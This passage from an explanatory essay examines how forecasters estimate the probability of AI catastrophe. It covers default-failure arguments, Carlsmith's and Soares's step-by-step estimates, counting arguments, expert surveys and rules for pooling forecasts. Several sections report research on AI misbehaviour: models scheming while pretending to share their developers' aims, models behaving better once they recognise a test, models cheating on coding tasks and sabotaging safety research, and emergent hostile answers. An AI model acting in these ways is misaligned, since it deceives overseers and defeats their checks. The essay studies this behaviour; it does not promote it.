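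Taleb and colleagues also argue that irreversible destruction does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying any probability above zero by an infinite harm gives infinity, so no finite benefit can justify the risk. They say this holds even when people expect the probability to be zero but aren't certain. The averaging rule already covers that case, because a probability can't be negative, so one that might be above zero has an average above zero. On their view, it makes no difference whether that average is one in ten or one in a trillion, so Nordhaus's asteroid example is a problem for their argument as well as for Weitzman's.

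Treating ruin as infinitely harmful also gives people no way to choose between two courses that could both end in ruin. Banning a technology, for example, might prevent one catastrophe but leave humanity defenceless against another, and both harms would count as infinite. People could instead choose the course with the lower probability of ruin, but they would then need the probability estimates that treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make unnecessary.

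To keep the principle from forbidding everything, Taleb and colleagues restrict it to harm that could spread across the whole world. They also exclude ordinary natural variation, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of such events over three billion years. That argument is hard to reconcile with their own warning that a record without ruin is no argument against ruin, and it is open to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described. To apply the principle, they have to judge how a given harm would spread. They recommend severe limits on genetically modified organisms, whose effects they think could spread through the global environment, but they consider the possible harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

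## What happens by default: arguing from the outcome that follows unless something prevents it

Many people who give AI catastrophe a high probability think only a narrow range of futures is safe, so disaster will follow unless somebody takes specific and difficult steps to prevent it. If they are right, a forecaster can be very unsure how the future will unfold and still be confident that it will end in disaster.

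### Default-success and default-failure

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of situation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as capable as people across most tasks.) In a default-success situation, things go well unless something specific goes wrong. Modern aviation became one through decades of engineering and habits such as using checklists. A crash now often requires several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a lost radio link and a pilot who skips a step.

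In a default-failure situation, things go badly unless something specific makes them go well. When Langosco writes a program unlike any he has written before, it usually fails on the first few runs. The failure is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one cause and any one of them would be enough, so the program still crashes after he fixes one bug. He also sees default failure when people try other things for the first time, such as launching a new rocket, and when a competent adversary is trying to break a system, as in computer security. An AI with its own goals could combine the two, since it would be a new technology that might also work against its makers.

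Langosco imagines an argument between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks that people are on course to build an AI smarter than themselves, that nobody knows how to control it or how to persuade everyone not to build it, and that every plausible scenario she has heard of ends with AI in charge, so she gives catastrophe a high probability. Bob calls this overconfident. He says that humans are bad at predicting new technologies, so Alice's estimate should be low once she allows for her uncertainty. Langosco doesn't give Alice and Bob numbers, because he has heard people make the same argument about very different ones. In one conversation Bob's side said 0.5% and Alice's about 10%, and in another Bob's said 10% and Alice's 90%, so Bob's argument was used both to reject an estimate of about 10% as too high and to defend one of 10% as suitably modest.

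Langosco thinks Alice and Bob disagree about the default, even though they may agree completely about how hard the future is to predict. If failure is the default, a poor understanding of the system is bad news. A head of security who believes her company's network is almost certainly insecure won't be reassured to hear that she doesn't fully understand it. Langosco thinks Bob should instead offer concrete reasons for optimism, such as the possibility that governments could delay AGI for decades while researchers learn to control it.

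Doubts about different parts of the problem can move a forecast in opposite directions. Langosco is more pessimistic because he does not know what abilities the first AI to surpass human scientists will have, and a safety plan that relies on a specific guess about those abilities will probably fail. He doubts that governments will restrict the training of large AI systems enough to cause a delay of more than ten years, but he isn't sure, which makes him more optimistic than if he were certain they would do nothing.

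Langosco's example of a successful forecast of this kind comes from people who said in February 2020 that Covid-19 was about 90% likely to be a disaster. They got most of the details wrong, but that hardly mattered. The example shows that confident predictions of disaster in a new situation can be reasonable, though it isn't evidence of how often they come true, because Langosco picked it after the event.

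He also argues that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 10%, because a new technology starts with an extinction risk close to zero. This is only partly true on the log-odds scale. From a starting point of 0.1%, reaching 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 111 to one, and moving from 10% to 90% takes a further 81 to one. Reaching 10% therefore already takes a lot of evidence, but reaching 90% takes nearly twice as much.

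### From 99% to 90%

Langosco accepts that someone whose model gives a 99% chance of disaster should usually lower that estimate to allow for mistakes in the model. He sketches how that might work for AI, using numbers he calls reasonable but not his own. The forecaster starts at 99% because almost every concrete scenario they imagine ends in extinction. They also think their model is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but most of the possible mistakes would make matters worse, since safety researchers who misjudge what the first AGI looks like will struggle to control it.

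The forecaster then looks for surprises that would help. Regulation might delay AGI by about ten years. Better tools for examining the inside of AI systems might produce convincing demonstrations that a system is dangerous, and more scientists might take the risk seriously and work on safety. Any particular combination of surprises that would prevent catastrophe is improbable, but there are many such combinations, and the forecaster gives them a total probability of about 10%. The estimated probability of catastrophe falls to 90%.

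In terms of the argument-failure formula, this forecaster thinks the model is almost certain to fail but has a fallback probability of about 90%. The 10% for helpful surprises is a rough guess, and somebody who spent a month thinking of possible rescues might give them 30%. The 99% is also a rough guess, because it too depends on what one person can imagine, and Cowen's point that destruction is easier to describe than successful adaptation applies to that person as well.

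### Endpoints that are easier to predict than paths

An ice cube left on a kitchen table will melt within a few hours, because heat flows from the warm room into the ice whatever its shape. This is easy to predict even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, the outline of the puddle or the minute when the last of the ice disappears.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue this way about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction, but they don't claim to know when it will arrive or how it would kill people. According to a critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they reason that training by such methods produces AIs with preferences very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they kill everyone as a side effect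 of pursuing those preferences.

We can predict an endpoint without knowing the path only if many different paths lead there, and either few interventions could divert them or people are unlikely to make the ones that could. Physics lets us predict that ice left in a warm room will melt, without knowing the details of how it melts. But to predict whether somebody will put the ice back in the freezer, we need to know about the people in the house.

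For AI, the paths converge if many different designs, companies and training methods would all produce goals incompatible with human survival. Whether anyone diverts them depends on governments and laboratories, some of which will have read the prediction and may act on it. The book's title is only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. To get the probability of extinction by a certain date, a reader has to multiply the probability of that claim by the chance that someone builds superintelligence by then. A reader who gives the claim a 95% chance of being true, and gives superintelligence a 60% chance of being built by 2050, should put extinction from that cause at 57%.

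The paths would also converge for a different reason than they do with ice. A beginner who plays a strong chess program will lose, although nobody can predict the program's moves, because it picks moves that lead to a win. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise rely on a system that steers toward an outcome and can overcome opposition. Their prediction would fail if the AI wasn't trying to reach any such outcome, or if people could still switch it off. The forecasts about ice and chess also rest on countless earlier cases, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The examples show that an endpoint can be predictable when the path isn't, but they don't show whether AI is such a case.

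### The arithmetic of steps

To turn a picture like this into a probability, analysts often list the conditions that an outcome requires, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply. If disaster requires six conditions at 70% each, its probability is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If safety is what requires six such conditions, the probability of disaster is about 88%.

| Probability of each condition | Chance of disaster if disaster needs all six | Chance of disaster if safety needs all six |
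|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 95% | 74% | 26% |
| 99% | 94% | 6% |

A forecaster who gives each of six conditions a 90% probability ends up with a total near 50%. If a critic calls 90% overconfident and persuades them to say 70%, the probability of catastrophe becomes 12% if all six conditions are needed for catastrophe, or 88% if all six are needed to avoid it. Moderating each step therefore makes the conclusion more extreme. For the total to be 50%, each condition must have a probability of about 89%, which many people would hesitate to give to any claim about the distant future.

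The two right-hand columns rest on different assumptions. In one, disaster requires all six conditions, so it is avoided if any one of them fails, while in the other, safety requires six things to go right, so a single failure leads to disaster. A forecaster has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth before multiplying, and this is what Alice and Bob disagreed about earlier.

### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's reply

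*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind for AI. Carlsmith broke disaster into six conditions and put the chance of all six being met by 2070 at about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, went through the same six conditions quickly and got 69%. Bates later adapted Carlsmith's model for a survey.

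| Condition, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| A version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
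| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith told readers not to put much weight on his exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for each condition, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A reader who now considers the first two conditions certain would get about 10% from the other four numbers, even if they think AI is no harder to control than Carlsmith thought it was in 2021.

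He also named several ways the method could mislead. People find it hard to imagine having already learned that the earlier conditions hold, and they avoid giving high probabilities, so each extra condition lowers the total too much. A catastrophe could also happen without meeting all six conditions, so he added a percentage point or two. He was more sceptical of the whole picture because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI risk with were already worried about it.

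Soares objected that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith had included a three-step version and gave its steps 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Changing the number of steps changed Soares's own answer by eight points.

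That is a small effect compared with the gap between 5% and 77%. If Soares had accepted Carlsmith's 65% for whether such AI arrives by 2070, he would still have got 59%. Most of the gap comes from their different views on how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, and how likely people are to contain the damage if they fail. Soares took the size of the gap as a sign that they disagreed about substance.

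Carlsmith had also restated his conditions as ways to avoid disaster, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares was unimpressed, because in that version any one condition is enough for survival, and guesses near 50% for six of them put the chance of survival near 63 in 64. He wanted a list of things that must all go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% respectively give a 22.5% chance of survival.

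Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that survival clearly doesn't require all three. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. If people have a 20% chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%. He thinks each argument has a true number of separate conditions, which a good formulation brings out. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them does require several unlikely things, so it is right to multiply their probabilities.

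*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's conditions describe how to avoid a catastrophe, but humanity also has to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 while dangerous AI is still spreading has not reached that state.

Soares set out his own model in a later essay, from 2022. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes it as one in which any of several failures can cause catastrophe. Survival requires, among other things, that researchers see every lethal problem in time and that the organization building the AI can tell a real solution from a fake one. If the items tend to succeed or fail together, a list of requirements for survival can overstate the risk as badly as a list of requirements for disaster can understate it. Soares acknowledges that his items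 are correlated through humanity's general competence, so adding more of them can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

This correlation can greatly change the estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of six requirements has a 95% chance of being met; if not, each has a 40% chance. The average chance of meeting a single requirement is then 51%, and multiplying six of those together gives a 1.8% chance of survival. The correct answer is 15%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. Much of Soares's pessimism therefore depends on one judgement about people and institutions, which he supports by citing the American government's handling of Covid-19.

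### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky made the general case against multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and concluded that Trump had a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. On Silver's numbers he should then have had a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

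Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such results. People fail to update enough on the earlier stages. A candidate who has got through four of them, for example, is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities for each stage, so a long enough list can make almost anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic is tempted to add stages.

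A separate article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, concedes that Silver's low forecast may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. It criticizes him for not accounting for how much four successes would reveal about the remaining two stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of only one likely route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted that it is hard to fully imagine the surprise of seeing several unlikely steps succeed. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get past each step, which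 works much better than guessing the total. A business can check those shares against its records, but nobody can do that for AI, so the comparison supports the method of multiplying probabilities more than it supports the probabilities being multiplied.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone adds up many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates each, and can thereby make almost anything look probable. People rarely write out the sum. They say "the case is disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes is enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total. A list of routes to catastrophe should give a probability for each, just as a list of steps should.

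### Counting possible goals

Multiplying the probabilities of steps cannot establish that disaster is the default. One common argument that it is the default says that far more of an advanced AI's possible goals are incompatible with human survival than compatible with it, so training will probably produce an incompatible one. This argument applies the principle of indifference to minds and, as with other uses of that principle, the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities.

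Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. Carlsmith noted in a later report that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on nearly all the rest of the 100 million possible pairs.

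Networks that fail in this way do exist, so a lack of them doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks scored almost perfectly on the examples but little better than chance on other data, while ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right. A count of solutions leaves out how strongly training favours some over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that AI has at most about a 0.1% chance of starting to scheme spontaneously.

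The criticism of the counting argument is convincing, but it only removes one reason to expect scheming, which isn't enough to justify a probability as low as 0.1%. As one reader pointed out, developers might reward scheming by accident, however many goals are possible.

Carlsmith defends a looser version of his argument with an example about restaurants. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give a sizeable probability to a Chinese restaurant. They might then learn that Bob played golf last week, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, but this gives them little reason to change their mind about the restaurant. Carlsmith argues that, in the same way, learning that training avoids one numerous kind of failure doesn't rule out another.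 The example works because the number of restaurants plausibly affects where people eat. The dispute is over whether the number of possible goals affects the outcome of training in a similar way.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* points out that of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether training can select for "doesn't kill people" as easily. A critic replied that human-friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of listing goals, unless somebody deliberately builds them in. Developers do try to build them in, by training on human writing and human judgements, so the count describes the difficulty before they start and is little evidence of how far they will succeed.

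Some researchers have tried to replace informal counting with theorems. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, which they treat as a form of power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such results. One gap is clear from the theorem itself, which covers perfect strategies for goals drawn from a list of all possible goals, whereas real training produces imperfect systems and doesn't draw their goals from such a list.

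### Other doubts about the default

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, collected further objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She grants that economic pressures favor building AI that pursues goals, but says the pressure might be weak and might produce systems that finish assigned tasks without trying to control the future. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force, however weak, as irresistible.

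Grace also questions whether an AI with slightly wrong values would be disastrous. Leaving the nose off a face is a horrible mistake, yet image generators learned to draw convincing faces from examples, without anyone writing down what makes a face look right. AI might learn human values in the same way. But early image generators drew badly, and their makers could see each mistake and try again. Drawing a typical face is also easier than searching for the image that a program rates most face-like, which may not look like a face. A powerful AI that searched for the highest-rated plan could have the same problem.

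Her broadest objection is that the argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what most people want and can do things no individual can, but they haven't disempowered humanity. Carlsmith's report contains a partial answer. Corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to an organization made up entirely of AIs. That difference would grow as AI takes over more of the work.

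### Learning from failure

Aviation is the best example for both Langosco and the sceptic. Early aircraft crashed often, but flying became a default-success activity because investigators studied the crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. A sceptic can say that most technologies start in default-failure and leave it as people learn from failures, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the first attempt will be far too pessimistic.

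Carlsmith takes this seriously. He expects small failures before large ones, followed by product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Humanity has also held back from technologies it could have pursued further. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power, and ethical objections stopped human cloning. His counterexample is climate change, which scientists first calculated in 1896 and governments have still not stopped.

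Learning from failures requires people to survive and notice them. A plane crash does not normally prevent later flights, and investigators can examine the wreckage for faults. But an AI seeking power might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Suppose a powerful system has ten potentially fatal flaws, each with an independent 90% chance of appearing harmlessly in time for engineers to fix it. They would catch all ten only 35% of the time. If the chance were 99% per flaw, they would catch all ten 90% of the time. This calculation depends on the assumption that one missed flaw is fatal, so that safety requires catching every flaw. A second line of defence, such as monitoring that can shut the system down, would change the result.

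A small experiment illustrates both sides. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to play well, but toward a goal its trainers hadn't intended. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers had to know which ambiguity to remove.

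### Who has to show what the default is

Langosco wants Bob to give concrete reasons for optimism. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* instead demands support from Yudkowsky and Soares for their prediction. It asks that the prediction follow from a theory with evidence behind it, not that they produce an unfriendly superintelligence, and it says their book offers mostly analogies.

Neither side can assume that its outcome is the default without evidence. "Disaster follows unless something prevents it" and "people fix problems as they arise" are both general claims about how AI development works, and someone who is unsure which is true should give weight to each. Suppose the risk is 90% if failure is the default and 2% if success is. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that failure is the default should put the risk at about 11%, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% should put it at 46%.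 Doubt about the default changes the estimate a lot, while doubt about the details of the future doesn't change it, so a critic who wants Alice to moderate her estimate should question her confidence about the default.

One source of evidence is how well training for good behaviour carries over to situations it didn't cover. If it carries over well, developers don't need to foresee every danger. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught two OpenAI models a set of rules against deception and then tested them on tasks unlike those in the training. Secret violations fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. After the training, the models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which made them behave better and may explain part of the improvement.

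Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can also make it behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues, in work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of character they were meant to be, so good behaviour may spread in the same way.

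*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with imaginary criminals. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks by itself as an agent. Telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. The researchers could find this remedy because the misbehavior was visible and did no lasting harm.

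## What a range of expert estimates shows and how to combine it

Informed people who read the same arguments about AI still give very different probabilities of catastrophe. News reports often summarize the disagreement as a range, such as from under 1% to over 99%. The ends of such a range are the estimates of the least and most worried people. It is not a confidence interval, which statisticians construct to contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases.

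Random error alone can produce a wide range of estimates. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%, and each forecaster makes a random error with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. Among 20 forecasters, the highest estimate will typically be about 42% and the lowest about 1.7%. Among 200, they will typically be about 63% and 0.7%. Asking more people therefore widens the range, even though it makes the average more accurate. A narrow range can also be misleading if everyone relied on the same mistaken argument.

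The midpoint of a range of estimates has no special significance. The midpoint between 1% and 90% is 45.5% on the probability scale but 23% on the log-odds scale. If one more person says 0.01%, the log-odds midpoint drops to 3%, whatever the estimates in between are.

A range also contains no analysis of what will happen. Readers can check the claims in an argument about the default outcome, such as how well good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. Someone who learns only that experts disagree has a reason to move toward the experts' estimates, which may be far from 50%. Hinton moved toward other experts' estimates when he gave 10% to 20% in public, although his own estimate was above 50%.

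### What recent surveys asked

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

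These answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median for 2100 is 2% if AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two experts who accept both figures could still disagree about the total risk. If these were the only two possibilities, an expert who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk at 2.8%, and one who gave it a 90% chance would put it at 9.2%. They would be disagreeing about the pace of technology, and could settle much of that disagreement by 2030.

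In September the institute put a similar question to four AI models, two made by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. Their median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, which for the later dates was between two and three times the experts' figure. For 2050, individual models ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute repeats the exercise every week, and each model searches the web before answering (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The four estimates are far from independent, because the models come from only two companies, learned from much of the same text, and can find the same published estimates in their searches, including those of the expert panel.

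*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, seems much more alarming. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, their average probability of catastrophic results within five years was at least 10%, assuming companies and governments took no new measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

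In this study, a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The threshold for deaths was 800 times lower than in the institute's surveys, which used a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

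The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%. This interval accounts for the chance that a different sample of experts would have given a different average, but not for the chance that experts in general are wrong or that the most worried are the most likely to answer. Some participants had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field. The 24 probabilities can't be added up, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

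The different definitions don't explain the whole gap. The institute's expert panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about 15% by 2031. The experts in the MIT study gave 21.5% by 2030 to one of their 24 risks alone, even though their threshold was the same for financial damage and far higher for deaths. Some of the difference may come from the intangible harms, which only the MIT study counted, and some from its use of averages instead of medians. The rest is probably disagreement between the two groups of experts.

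People can also use one name for two different questions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that "p(doom)" usually means the probability of human extinction this century, but that a second version assumes that AI able to outperform people at all economically valuable work has already arrived. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superintelligence, the second figure can be compared with the first only after it is multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives. Even people who run surveys can mix up their questions. The institute corrected its post *Introducing LEAP*, about the expert panel, after readers found that it had misdescribed a question in which people predicted what others would conclude.

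### Why the two sides did not converge

Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question and has months to discuss it. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting contests, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. From June to October, participants made forecasts and exchanged arguments in teams, and they could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. One of the organizers told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

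| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The two groups' median forecasts differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe from any cause (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*) but by a factor of eight on extinction by AI, and months of argument did little to narrow these gaps. The definition of the event mattered about as much as the choice of group. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, more than five times their figure for extinction by AI. Short-run accuracy doesn't help to choose between the groups, since they did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion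 Tournament*.

The organizers also questioned members of the public and found that the form of the question could greatly change the answer. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and one in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and showed different example probabilities. Tournament participants had also seen examples, in background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

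A follow-up project in 2023 examined why people disagree so much about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading and debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population or the economy tiny for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate was only partly responsible for that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the increased attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

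Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of it either. One of the best test questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

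They disagreed much more about what would happen after that, and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making most lives very bad, and the sceptics gave 30%. The two groups therefore nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years, although their estimates of the risk by 2100, which cover a narrower set of outcomes, differ by a factor of more than 150. This suggests that the sceptics' 0.12% estimate for 2100 is low largely because they expect little of the danger to come this century.

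The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The same dispute over reference classes and chains of argument divides individual writers on AI risk, and eight weeks of discussion did not resolve it. The project can't show how common either view is, because it had only 22 participants and the organizers chose them because they disagreed.

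### Three ways to pool forecasts

Combining several forecasts into a single probability requires a pooling rule. Suppose five experts answer the same question with 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 95%. The median is 10% and the arithmetic mean is 31%. The geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability, is also about 10%. It matches the median only by coincidence, and the match disappears if one expert gives a different answer.

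| Rule | Original five answers | If 95% becomes 99.9% | If 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 31% | 32% | 31% |

The median is popular because one person can't move it far, so a typing error or a deliberate exaggeration does little damage. But it doesn't use much of the information in the estimates. In this example, the two highest answers could both fall to 11% without changing it. Medians for separate risks may also fail to add up. Suppose three experts agree that exactly one of three disasters will happen, but each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. The median for each disaster is 10%, so the medians total 30%, while the arithmetic means total 100%.

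The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether experts update on shared evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose all five experts learn something that is nine times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not. The pooled probability rises from 10% to 51% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 31% gives 80%, but pooling the five updated estimates gives only 50%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also increase the weight of the experts who gave catastrophe a high probability, which raises the 50% to 80%.

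The main weakness of the geometric mean of odds is its sensitivity to tiny probabilities. If the most optimistic expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled figure falls from 10% to 3%, although few people can tell those two probabilities apart. If one expert says zero, the pooled figure is zero unless another says 100%.

An arithmetic mean makes sense when the experts hold rival theories and any of them might be right. It follows the usual rule for an uncertain probability, which is to average the possible values, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is 31%, mostly because of the 50% and 95% estimates.

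The choice of rule matters a great deal for AI. The final medians from the 2023 project were 0.12% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here, since the groups understood each other and still disagreed about how the world works. But weighting them equally assumes that they are equally likely to be right. If someone gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right, the pooled estimate falls to about 2%, still 17 times the sceptics' estimate.

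A large survey has the same problem, because whoever picks the respondents also decides how much weight each view gets. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. Inviting different experts could have changed the median even if the evidence stayed the same.

Results from ordinary forecasting do little to settle which pooling rule is best. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had an AI system make ten forecasts for each question and pooled them in several ways. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. A single forecast scored 0.1182, the mean 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. Pooling clearly helped, but the mean and median did almost equally well. Ten runs of one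 system seldom differ as much as experts on AI risk do, so this is a weak test of how to pool expert estimates that range from 0.1% to 95%.

### Why pooled forecasts are often too cautious

If forecasters have different pieces of evidence, the pooled forecast should often be more confident than any of theirs. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if an event is coming than if it isn't. Each moves to 80%, so their average is also 80%. But someone with both pieces would have odds of sixteen to one and should say 94%.

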